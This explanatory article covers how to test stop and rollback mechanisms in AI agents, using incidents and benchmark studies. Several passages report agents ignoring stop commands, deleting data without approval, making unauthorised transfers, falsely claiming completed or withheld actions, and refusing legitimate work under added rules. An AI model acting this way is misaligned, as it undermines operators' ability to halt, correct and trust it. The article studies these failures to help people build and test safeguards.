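# Testing whether stop and rollback mechanisms in autonomous AI agents work

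## What stop and rollback mechanisms are, and how they fail unnoticed

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly reads the state of a task, chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool and reads the result. Agents send e-mail, issue refunds and edit company databases. The people who build and use them add two kinds of safeguard. A stop mechanism is anything meant to halt an agent, and a rollback mechanism is anything meant to return the agent and its surroundings to an acceptable earlier state. Testing either one means finding out whether it changes what happens when somebody needs it. Without a test, a broken mechanism can go unnoticed, because a disconnected stop button, for example, looks the same as a working one until somebody presses it.

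Suppose an online shop has an agent handle a cancelled order. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs the tools it names, keeps the agent's state and enforces the shop's limits. Each request to run a tool is a tool call. The agent makes three tool calls to mark the order as cancelled in the shop's database, ask the payment provider to refund $80, and e-mail the customer. Each call leaves a side effect, a change outside the agent's own process, so shutting the agent down does not reverse the refund.

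Every side effect has a commit point, after which the tool alone can no longer take the action back. The e-mail is committed when the mail server accepts the message, and the refund when the payment provider accepts the request. The database can hold a change in an open transaction and discard it at any time before the transaction closes. A stop must arrive before the commit point to prevent the effect. If it arrives later, it can prevent only further effects, and the shop needs a rollback for those already committed.

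### The common mechanisms

The first five rows below are stop mechanisms and the other four belong to rollback.

| Mechanism | How it works | Where it stops short |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The harness pauses before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it | Actions that nobody marked as sensitive go through |
| Cancellation | A person or program sends a stop signal, and the harness ends the loop when it next checks for one | A tool call already under way may finish |
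| Timeout | The harness gives up on a call, or on the whole run, after a fixed time | The remote service may complete the work anyway |
| Automatic breaker | The harness counts errors, spending or calls and blocks further calls past a limit | Damage below the limit does not trip it |
| Credential revocation | An administrator withdraws the key with which the agent logs in, and services refuse its later requests | Requests that a service has already accepted still go ahead |
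| Checkpoint restore | The harness reloads a saved copy of selected state | Anything outside the copy stays as the agent left it |
| Compensating action | The system takes a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund after a charge | The original action still happened, and people may have acted on it |
| Idempotency key | The harness labels a request, and the receiving service carries out repeats with that label only once | It prevents a second effect and does nothing about the first |
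| Backup restore | An operator loads an older copy of a whole database or disk | Legitimate work done since the copy disappears |

The idempotency key is in the table because recovery usually involves repeating something, though the key undoes nothing by itself. If the shop restores its agent to a checkpoint from before the refund, the agent has no record of having paid and may well pay again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, singles out the hazard that the outside world treats a request regenerated after a restore as a new one.

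Credential revocation works outside the agent's own software, which makes it attractive when operators no longer trust that software. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to give each agent workload its own identity, so that they can limit or revoke its access individually. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, prefers credentials that expire automatically. Expiry has an advantage over a kill switch because it ends access even if nobody notices anything wrong.

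Some designs do more than allow or block an action. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six ways to interrupt an agent: pause it, escalate to a person, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer the action, or roll back an effect that has already happened. Tallam built the core that makes these decisions and found that it decides within microseconds, but has not yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark. The measurements therefore don't show whether a decision takes effect in the payment system or the mailbox.

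### From trigger to confirmed recovery

For a stop and rollback to help, five things have to happen in order. The trigger, which is the condition or command meant to activate the mechanism, has to fire. The signal has to reach the part of the system that can act on it. Side effects have to stop. The affected systems have to return to their earlier state. Finally, someone has to confirm all this by checking those systems directly.

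Each link can break even when the code for it is visibly there. In the shop example, the agent might start refunding orders that nobody cancelled.

- The shop has a breaker that trips after ten errors, but a mistaken refund is a successful call, so the error count stays at zero and the trigger never fires.
- The owner presses Cancel. The harness checks for cancellation only between tool calls, and the agent is in the middle of one long call that works through 400 orders.
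- The harness does end the loop, and the screen shows "Stopped". The agent had already passed the refunds to a background queue, which goes on sending them. (An approval gate can leak in a similar way, when another tool reaches the same effect without passing the gate.)
- The checkpoint brings back the conversation and the order table. The money is with the payment provider, outside the copy.
- The agent reports that it has reversed everything, and nobody opens the payment provider's ledger.

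In each of these cases, a reviewer reading the code would find a breaker, a cancel button and a checkpoint. The chance of failure also grows with each link. If each of the five links held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time (0.9^5).

Ordinary success tests miss these failures because they never trigger the stop or rollback mechanism. A typical agent benchmark checks whether the agent completed a task. If no run calls for a stop, a developer could delete the stop mechanism without changing the score. Ding and colleagues make a related criticism of AppWorld and τ-bench, where agents act on simulated apps or serve simulated customers. These benchmarks check whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

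### Three incidents

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to take no action until she approved. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses older parts of a conversation to fit the model's limit on input text. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), compaction dropped her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands kept running. They stopped only when she ran to her computer and killed all the processes on it, according to her messages quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

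Two mechanisms failed here, for different reasons. The approval gate was a sentence in the conversation, and it stopped working when compaction removed that sentence. Yue had tested the gate. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she had first run the agent on a small "toy" inbox and later called this a "rookie mistake". The trial had gone well for weeks, according to The Daily Star, but the small inbox had not triggered compaction.

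It is less certain why the typed stops failed. OpenClaw's documentation gives a fixed list of phrases that abort a task, each of which must be sent as a separate message. In version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Willison posted Yue's account, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, which now contains all three phrases Yue typed. The timing suggests that her words matched nothing on the list that day and the trigger never fired. However, a recognised phrase stuck in a queue behind running commands would have looked the same from her phone, and the two faults need different repairs.

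Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. Its reply began, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the model's context during the deletions, even though it seems to contradict the compaction explanation.

An agent's account of its own safeguards misled a user more seriously in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a freeze on code changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent first answered that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". By either account the agent's answer was wrong, and a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable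 data.

Lemkin found out what Replit's rollback covered by trying it during an emergency. Reading the documentation would not have settled the question. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, including database changes. But the same passage gave the scope as the "entire development environment", and the deleted data was in production. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced automatic separation of development and production databases, along with improvements to the rollback system.

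The best-documented case of the three doesn't involve AI. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, began wiping the main database server instead of the standby. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake, but about 300 GB had already been deleted. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reviews each recovery procedure. A daily job was supposed to export the database to cloud storage, but the storage was empty. The job ran on a server where GitLab's software package defaulted to version 9.2 of the export tool, while the database was on version 9.6, so the tool quit with an error every time. The scheduler e-mailed warnings, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required sender authentication. GitLab had never turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed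 the other backups were enough. The standby server couldn't be used for recovery because engineers had already emptied it while trying to repair the copying between the two servers.

GitLab restored the site from a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying the data back took around 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. The snapshot procedure strips out webhooks, the automatic messages that GitLab sends to other services, so the engineers had to recover those separately. GitLab said that nobody had regularly tested the backups because nobody was responsible for it.

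An agent with write access to a database depends on the same kind of backup job, and can empty it faster than a tired engineer could. But these three cases became public because they went badly, so they show how the links break but can't be used to estimate how often.

### What researchers have measured

The research literature does not fill that gap. Ding and colleagues collected 435 works on agents with lasting state and recorded which operations each one dealt with. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 200 with writing it, and only 27, about 6 per cent, offered any rollback mechanism. They found none that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

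The 6 per cent is a share of 435 research works, which include benchmarks, other surveys and older papers on human memory, so it can't be used to estimate how many products have a rollback. The figure of 27 also combines three things: reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues warn that the last of these, which matters most for the shop and its $80, is rarer than the total suggests. The labels are also rough. A second person coded 236 of the works blind, and of the 19 that at least one coder gave the rollback label, both coders gave it to 11.

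"None measures recovery" is slightly too strong, because the survey by Ding and colleagues credits two works with starting to measure it. MEMPROBE treats recoverable memory as separate from finishing the task, and MTTR-A measures how long a group of agents takes to detect and recover from reasoning that has drifted off course. As the survey describes them, both concern the agents' internal state, and neither would show whether refunded money came back.

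The broad imbalance probably survives these doubts. Ding and colleagues searched deliberately for work on rollback and related controls, which should have pushed the number up, and a few disputed labels cannot close a gap between 27 and 269. Companies may of course test recovery privately and publish nothing. For anyone outside those companies the practical result is the same: there is hardly any published success rate to rely on, even as lawmakers begin to demand stops by statute, as in a bill put before the US Congress in July 2026. Whoever depends on a particular mechanism has to test it, and the questions come in a natural order:

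1. What exactly should the mechanism do, on which trigger and how quickly, and what record outside the agent will show whether it did?
2. Does the trigger fire when it should, and stay quiet otherwise?
3. Once it fires, do side effects cease, including calls under way and work waiting in queues?
4. Does anything turn out differently when the tester switches the mechanism off?
5. If a tool fails halfway through a task, does the agent recover?
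6. Of the side effects that a rollback could reverse, how many did it reverse, and did it cause any new ones?
7. How many runs stand behind each answer, how recent are they, and did anyone other than the builder check them?

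## Writing down what the mechanism must do, and how to observe it

A single test run can prove a requirement false only if the requirement specifies the effect, the moment from which that effect is forbidden, and the record that will show whether it happened. "The agent can be stopped" specifies none of these, so no test can refute it. If a refund goes out three seconds after someone presses Cancel, the agent's vendor can answer that the agent did stop, just not instantly.

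### Four clauses for a stop

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, wrote such requirements for agent frameworks, the toolkits from which developers build a harness. The frameworks' documentation presents approval gates, cancellation and timeouts as ways to keep an action from happening, but offers no formal specification of what they guarantee. Khan spelled out the implied guarantee in four clauses:

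1. Between the pause for approval and the decision, no gated effect happens.
2. A rejected effect never happens.
3. After the run resumes, each logical effect happens at most once.
4. Once the caller has seen the cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run lands.

A gated effect is one that requires approval. The caller is the person or program that asked for the stop. A logical effect is one intended change, such as the refund for one returned item, no matter how many requests the harness sends to make it.

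Khan judges every clause at the commit point. An agent that drafts a refund during the pause, or submits it to a gate that holds it, has not violated any clause. If the payment provider has accepted the refund, the run has violated clause 1, even if the money takes days to arrive. Each clause therefore gets a yes or a no for each run. Khan defined what would count as a violation before running any test. Otherwise, a tester who sees a late refund could excuse it as "already under way".

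None of the six frameworks Khan then tested met the whole contract. Khan concedes that their developers could reply that they never promised to meet it, and describes the result as a mismatch between what the documentation leads operators to expect and what the software does. A company that writes the contract's clauses into its own requirements doesn't have to settle what the developers promised.

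The four clauses need some additions before they can serve as a specification. They only forbid things, so a gate that blocked every refund forever would satisfy them. The specification must also require that approved work goes through. Clause 4 applies only once the caller sees the stop, and one framework reported a timeout only after the overdue work had finished. The work took effect after the deadline, but the clause still held because nothing took effect after the report. The specification therefore also needs a time limit on reporting the stop. "Never" in clause 2 also needs a time limit, because a test has to end. The observation period should outlast the longest delay and the last automatic retry in any queue.

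Some payment providers first authorise a payment, which reserves the money, and capture it later. This doesn't fit Khan's definition, which assumes one commit point per effect, so Khan treats authorisation and capture as two effects with separate decisions. If someone approves the authorisation but rejects the capture, the money is still reserved, and rollback must release it.

### What the agent changes, and what anyone can undo

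All four clauses refer to effects, so the tester needs a list of those effects. The list can leave out the agent's own context because, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes, the harness can always cut that context back to an earlier point.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents whose tool calls fail partway, distinguishes between the request the agent sends, the change the remote service commits, and the business result the task demands. Suppose the reply to an $80 refund request gets lost and the agent sends the request again. Without an idempotency key, the provider commits two refunds. A careless check of the business result would pass because the customer has her money back, but the shop has paid $160. With a key that the provider honours, the two requests produce one refund, and a tester who counted requests would wrongly report a fault.

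Counting duplicates also requires a rule for when two changes count as the same change. Sah and colleagues compute their keys from the task and the arguments of the call, assuming that identical calls within a task mean the same change. If a shop owes $20 for each of two identical mugs, that rule would treat the second refund as a duplicate and drop it. Labelling each refund with the number of the returned item avoids the problem.

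The inventory classifies effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary apps through their screens, gives an example of each. Clearing a draft text field is reversible, a cancellation message can compensate for a mistaken notification, and deleting an account archive is irreversible.

The specification should define "reversible" strictly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever runs the rollback can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log may contain the earlier state, but it doesn't enable anyone to write it back.

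Researchers classify similar actions differently. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to outsiders in their least recoverable class even if the sender can delete the message, while *Task-State Governance* counts a mistaken notification as compensatable. It also lists financial settlements as irreversible, whereas Sah and colleagues class a cross-border wire transfer as compensatable. The right class depends largely on whether the customer acts on the message before the correction arrives, or whether the bank will send the money back, so each deployment has to classify its own effects.

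Ready-made reversibility labels are a weak substitute for writing down what the mechanism must do. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a registry of 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. The registry had marked 31 of these as exactly restorable, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools. Across all classes, 75 of Sufi's 148 ratings matched the registry and 67 were stricter. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, so the review doesn't establish whether his ratings or the registry's were right. Still, the disagreement is a reason to check the "reversible" labels first.

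Even an exact restoration can erase later work, as restoring a backup does. This happened in file tests by Waghmare and Sufi. A better requirement is to remove the agent's change and keep later work. When the harness acts, it also has to record what it would need to trace and reverse the action. For a refund, that would include the provider's transaction number. Ding and colleagues point out that without this record, a system cannot roll back the action, even in principle.

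### Two oracles

In software testing, an oracle is the check that decides whether a run passed. Testing a stop or a rollback requires two oracles. A final-state oracle reads the affected systems after the run and compares their contents with what they should be. An effect-history oracle checks a record of every effect in order.

Suppose the agent pays out $80 after a rejection, and a cleanup routine cancels the payment a minute later. The balance ends up correct, and only the history shows that clause 2 failed. But a history includes only the calls that pass through the recorder. Sah and colleagues record calls in a proxy, a program between the agent and the services. If a background worker paid refunds through its own connection, the proxy would not record them.

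Each entry in their record holds the call's number, tool, target, type of operation, arguments, time and any error. Two more fields show whether the change committed and whether the agent received confirmation. These have to be separate because a change can commit even if the reply confirming it is lost.

Agents fairly often break rules even when they reach the correct final state. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found a procedural violation in 48. This sounds worse than it is, because one common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a more relevant finding by Rabinovich and colleagues that, in the benchmark's airline tasks, 8 to 17 per cent of the calls that changed data broke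 the policy even when the final state was right.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) writes down permitted changes separately from the goal. This helps because a run can reach its goal and still make a change that nobody permitted, such as altering somebody else's address while refunding the right customer.

Neither oracle should rely on the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the database in AppWorld. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, in 75.8 per cent of failures the agent claimed to have finished but the database showed otherwise. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a travel agent that clicked "Pay" and reported a "Payment has been completed" dialog that never appeared in the tool's output. It then entered the unconfirmed booking in a real calendar. The problem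 persists in newer models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them.

A second model that reads the transcript does not reliably catch forbidden actions. In Im's experiment on tau2-bench, two people labelled 120 episodes and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it. An AI judge passed 10 or 11 of these episodes, depending on what it was given to read, and a stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. A simple rule, which compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred, caught all 11. The rule had an advantage because the benchmark states whether each task calls for a change, whereas a shop would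 have to write a specification to establish that. The rule would also miss a refund of the wrong amount.

A dashboard that takes its "Stopped" status from the harness being tested is no better evidence than the harness's own report. The tester should read the payment provider's records through a separate login. Im applies a useful rule to the agent's safeguards: a check counts as carried out only if the record points to evidence for it, such as a particular tool call.

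### Attempts and effects

If no refund appears after a stop, the mechanism may have blocked one, or the agent may have had none left to send. To tell which happened, the test must record the agent's attempted actions as well as their effects.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, had two models make transfers in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. They counted attempted violations in an environment that blocked forbidden transfers, and completed ones in an environment that let them through. On tasks that required arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82 per cent of cases with blocking and completed one in 41 per cent without it.

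The design used by Yu and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that blocking suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions, because the software blocked nothing in the runs that produced the 41 per cent. With identical prompts and no random sampling, the two rates should have been about equal, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. Its table also labels the 82 per cent "attempt or execution", the 41 per cent appears only in the text, and the number of cases is given as 50 in one place and 100 in another.

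The distinction is sound even if the numbers are unreliable, provided the tester records attempts and effects in the same run. An attempt that a gate holds does not violate Khan's clauses, and it makes the trial informative by showing that the mechanism had something to stop. If a stop kills the agent's process, it prevents further attempts, so the tester needs to know that a call was under way or a job was waiting when the stop arrived. A trial with nothing to stop is void and shouldn't count as a pass.

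### Testing the oracle with planted errors

An oracle that passes every run may be broken. Sah and colleagues tested their oracles on 72 staged cases, six for each of 12 workflows: a clean success, a duplicate change, a missing change, changes in the wrong order, a corrupted final state and an unhandled error. The oracles classified all 72 correctly. The clean cases are essential because an oracle that failed every run would also catch every planted error.

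The software still left one log field empty, so one measure, the share of runs in which every effect happened exactly once, at first came out as 0 per cent for every method. The researchers recomputed it from the raw log without repeating any runs. They were lucky that the fault affected this measure, because a false zero in a count of duplicates would have looked like an excellent result.

Khan instead planted five errors in the code of the mechanism, a gate Khan had built to enforce the four clauses. One error, for example, swapped the verdicts for release and rejection. A checker that ran operations one after another found four of the errors. The fifth had an effect only when a decision and a cancellation arrived together, and finding it required a checker that tried different orderings of simultaneous operations. Errors planted to test a stop should therefore include effects that land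 just before and just after the stop.

### Requirements for an invented refund agent

The agent below and its figures are invented. A shop's agent handles returned goods. When a customer wants to return an $80 lamp, the agent proposes a refund, which a member of staff approves or rejects. If they approve it, the agent makes five changes, all labelled with the same return number. The shipping job books a courier to collect the lamp. One approval covers all five changes, because even e-mailing the customer a promise of money before the decision would be a mistake.

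| Effect | Commit point | Class | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | The accounts database closes the transaction | Compensatable: accountants add a reversing entry and keep the original | Accounts database, through the tester's own login |
| Payment of $80 | The payment provider accepts the request | Compensatable for 30 minutes, while the provider allows cancellation; irreversible afterwards | Provider's list of transactions |
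| Note in the customer's record | The customer database saves the note | Reversible: only staff can see it, and the database keeps the old text | Change history of the customer database |
| Queued shipping job | The courier accepts the booking, ten minutes after the job enters the queue | Compensatable: the shop can cancel the booking (before the commit point it can delete the job) | Contents of the queue and the courier's list of bookings |
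| E-mail to the customer | The mail server accepts the message | Irreversible | A test mailbox that stands in for the customer's |

The stop requirements are:

1. Within five seconds of a staff member pressing Stop, the harness reports "stopped".
2. From the request for approval until the decision, none of the five effects commits, even if the decision takes all weekend.
3. After a rejection, none of the five effects commits for that return number. The tester watches for two hours, because the slowest automatic retry comes after one.
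4. After an approval, a restart or a retry, each effect commits at most once per return number.
5. After the harness reports "stopped", none of the five effects commits during the same two-hour watch. This covers calls under way and the shipping job in the queue.
6. If staff approve a refund and nobody stops it, all five effects commit within 15 minutes. Stopping one refund does not hold up the others.

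The rollback requirements are:

7. Rollback starts on a staff member's command, once the run has stopped or finished, and ends within two minutes.
8. If the ledger entry committed, the ledger contains exactly one reversing entry, and the original remains.
9. If the command comes within 25 minutes of the payment, the provider's list shows the payment as cancelled. If it comes later, the rollback leaves the payment alone and passes the case to a named person.
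10. The agent's note is gone and everything that staff have written since is still there. If the two overlap, the rollback changes nothing in the record and alerts staff.
11. The queue holds no job for the return, and the courier's list shows no active booking.
12. If the first e-mail went out, the customer receives one correction. The rollback never reports that e-mail as undone.
13. Nothing else changes, and running the rollback twice has the same result as running it once. Its report lists each effect as restored, offset or still standing, and both oracles agree with the list.

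Even a stop that works perfectly can leave the shop's books wrong. If it arrives between the payment and the ledger entry, requirement 5 blocks the entry, and $80 is unaccounted for until somebody runs the rollback. The rollback's effects, such as the reversing entry and the correction e-mail, happen after the stop, so the harness gives each rollback a separate run number to keep the oracle from counting them as violations.

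## Checking that the trigger fires when it should

A trigger can fail to fire when the condition for stopping is present (a missed stop) or fire when nothing is wrong (a false stop). Testers need runs that contain a fault to detect missed stops and runs without one to detect false stops.

Suppose the shop's harness has a breaker that should halt the agent whenever it tries to refund an order that nobody returned. A tester stages 50 runs with such a refund and 200 without (the counts are invented).

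| Test runs | Breaker fired | Breaker stayed quiet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a refund for an unreturned order | 46 | 4 | Missed stops: 4/50 = 8% |
| 200 without one | 6 | 194 | False stops: 6/200 = 3% |

Across both groups, the breaker was correct in 240 of 250 runs, or 96 per cent. But a disconnected breaker would score 80 per cent on the same runs by never firing, so testers should report the two groups' rates separately.

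A false-stop rate of 3 per cent may also mean that most stops are false, if real faults are rare. If one real run in 1,000 involves an unreturned order, then 10,000 runs contain 10 faults, and the breaker catches about nine of them while producing about 300 false stops. Staff would find a real problem behind roughly one stop in 34, and would probably soon start dismissing stops without reading them.

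The two groups of runs should differ only in the condition that ought to set off the trigger. If every faulty run also involves a large refund, the breaker may be reacting to the amount rather than the fault. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark of 263 matched pairs of tasks. In each pair, a single change to the request, the tools or the data determines whether the agent should carry out the task or decline it. The agent earns credit only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that refuses at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25 per cent. A breaker can be scored the same way, earning credit only if it fires on the faulty run and not on the matching sound one.

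Easy cases make both error rates look too low. The runs that should continue need to include near misses, such as two legitimate $20 refunds for two identical mugs, or nine errors where the limit is ten. If staff can stop the agent by typing, these runs also need to include a customer's message that merely contains the word "stop". The runs that should stop need to be as long and cluttered as real work, since Yue's approval gate worked on her toy inbox but failed on the full one.

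Reducing missed problems often increases false alarms, and vice versa. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) gave the coding agent Claude Code 15 written rules drawn from earlier failures. Each of their 100 test tasks mixed legitimate steps with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, and they ran every task three times with the rules and three times without. The share of runs that mishandled the planted problem fell from 75 per cent without the rules to 37 per cent with them. But the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of the 300 runs with the rules, compared with none of the runs without them. The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, which may have biased their verdicts. Every task contained a planted problem, so the experiment doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

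### Triggers that measure the wrong thing

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studied triggers in production, on a platform where agents write, test and repair software from a project description. The platform's team logged 147 incidents as it diagnosed them. The paper calls a cause confirmed only if the team removed the fix and saw the failure return. One weakness is that the people who built the platform also diagnosed its failures. They also recorded only the failures they thought worth including, so the incidents show how triggers fail but not how often.

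In one incident, an agent assigned to verify other agents' work made an identical tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so none of the platform's error-based guards could fire. The platform also limited the number of steps, but the limit grew with the size of the job and was high enough to allow the loop. The loop ended when a person noticed it and killed the run.

Catching such a loop requires a different signal, so the platform now stops a session after four identical calls, which would probably have ended this loop within a minute. Another rule stops a session after four turns that neither change anything nor find anything new. Rules of this kind also cause false stops. In one incident, the platform classified an agent's checks of files it had just edited as unproductive. The team then added a comparison of the files' contents, so that reading a changed file counts as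 progress but rereading an unchanged one does not.

In the second case, a breaker fired too readily. When a component failed its tests, an agent repaired it in rounds, and a stall detector was supposed to end repairs that were making no progress. After each round, the detector computed a fingerprint, a short code derived from the identifiers in the failure report. If the fingerprint stayed the same, the detector counted the repair as stalled. For one class of failures, however, the only identifier was the name of the failed check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. Shaikh and colleagues found that the detector was therefore bound to count every repair by a model as stalled on its third round.

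One run had all six components complete at its peak but ended with three. During the rounds that led to the stop, the leading component went from crashing before any test could run, to five failing tests, to two. Both remaining failures came from a single missing entry in a data structure. A second guard was supposed to give extra rounds to repairs that were making progress, but it read the same constant value and could never fire.

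This stall detector stopped every run, so a test using only hopeless repairs would have found no missed stops. The error-based guards would have done equally well in a test using only healthy runs.

It helps to check the signal by itself before measuring either error rate. The tester records its value, introduces the condition, changes nothing else, and records the value again. If the value hasn't changed, no threshold can make the trigger work. For the stall detector, the tester would have compared the fingerprint of the round with five failing tests to that of the round with two. For the shop's breaker, the tester adds one refund for an unreturned order and checks whether the breaker's count rises by one.

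The signal must also stay the same when the condition it tracks has not changed. If a fingerprint included the time of day, it would change after every round, and the stall detector would never fire. Shaikh and colleagues propose measuring the share of a breaker's decisions that rest on evidence that is not wholly constant. This measure correctly gives zero for the four faulty repair paths they found, but it would miss this fault, giving 100 per cent for a fingerprint that includes the time.

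Their own check of the repaired detector covers both directions. The team replayed a recorded repair that was converging and another that was stuck. With the fix in place, the first continued and the second stopped. When they removed the new filter for constant identifiers, the detector again stopped the converging repair on its third round. When they removed a different part of the fix, the stuck repair never stopped. (The team applies the same standard to its other guards, and deleted two that no deliberate fault could make fail.)

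These replays show that the detector can now tell the two recordings apart, but they don't show how often it errs, which Shaikh and colleagues have not measured. One obstacle is that the platform reports a stall, an exhausted budget and a correctly suppressed duplicate as the same fatal outcome. Similarly, if the log for the shop's breaker recorded only "run ended", a run that halted because it had used up its budget would look like a successful stop. The harness therefore has to log which trigger fired and on what evidence.

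### When enforcement blocks correct work

Shaikh and colleagues list twelve incidents, including the faulty stall detector, in which the platform's enforcement blocked work that the team later confirmed was correct. Each ended with a component lost or its repair budget exhausted. In the most wasteful incident, a rule restricted an agent to the files named in a diagnosis. The diagnosis was wrong, so the agent could not even read the file that contained the defect, and it spent 107 turns without getting a change accepted. Another check rejected code 16 times across four services for using a standard pattern documented by the framework's makers.

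The list is somewhat mixed. In one case the platform approved something it should have rejected, and in another it sent healthy components for repair and three of them got worse. The list also comes from an unusually strict platform, and more gates mean more chances to block something, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the incidents show why false stops are easy to overlook. The agent accepts the rejection, tries again, gets the same rejection and eventually runs out of budget, which looks in the records as if the agent couldn't do the job.

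The team's remedy is easy to copy. Each time the service starts, it runs thirteen gates on a collection of work known to be correct, and does not start if any gate rejects an item. The team also altered each item to confirm that the gate would reject a bad version. The whole check takes about 36 milliseconds. A shop could keep a similar collection of awkward but legitimate refunds, and add to it whenever it finds a false stop.

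Another of the remedies suits payments less well. The platform grants an agent access to a file on the third request after refusing it twice, on the assumption that an agent that keeps asking for a file it owns is probably right about the diagnosis. In one run, this rule let through five files, including one whose exclusion had led to the loss of a component the day before. A gate on refunds should not approve a request because it is repeated, since an agent stuck on a mistaken refund would also keep asking. It could pass the repeated request to a person instead.

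### Leaving the decision to the model

Many deployments have no coded trigger for most dangers. They rely on the model to detect a problem or to stop when someone tells it to. Both behaviors can be tested, and the published results are poor.

Liu and colleagues ran 17 models through their 263 pairs, once per task, in simulated environments. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 per cent of those they should have declined. The remaining 41 per cent includes more than forbidden actions, because the benchmark requires an explicit refusal or a question, and in about 18 per cent of the runs that called for one, the agent held back without saying so. A tester who cares only whether the refund went out would count those runs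 as stops, though the user would not know what had happened.

Liu and colleagues found that agents were no more likely to stop when the request itself contained the reason than when the reason turned up halfway through. The kind of problem mattered more. The models got 67 per cent of pairs right when the agent lacked a tool it needed, but only 28 per cent when two sources of information conflicted. They were also no more careful when an action would change something, declining correctly in 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved such an action and 61.8 per cent of those that asked only for information.

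When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had returned that reason to the agent. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required check was unavailable. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 2.6 per cent of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back, which is another reason to check the ledger. Two weaknesses of the benchmark are that AI systems generated the tasks and that GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, judged the replies. However, human reviewers rated 94 to 98 per cent of a sample of the tasks as well designed, and a log of tool calls, not the judge, established whether an agent had acted.

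An explicit order to stop may be a fairer test than a hidden contradiction. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports a test in which 40 agents, running on two models, received a stop order in the middle of a routine check of a computer's health. The order arrived in the prompt for half of them and at the end of a tool's output for the other half. None stopped, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the task. All 20 agents that received the order in the prompt acknowledged it, often after finishing, while none of the others mentioned it.

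The experiment was small and its task harmless, and an agent might behave differently halfway through 400 refunds. Agents also have good reason to distrust orders in tool output, since an attacker could plant them there. Neither point explains why the 20 agents that acknowledged the order carried on.

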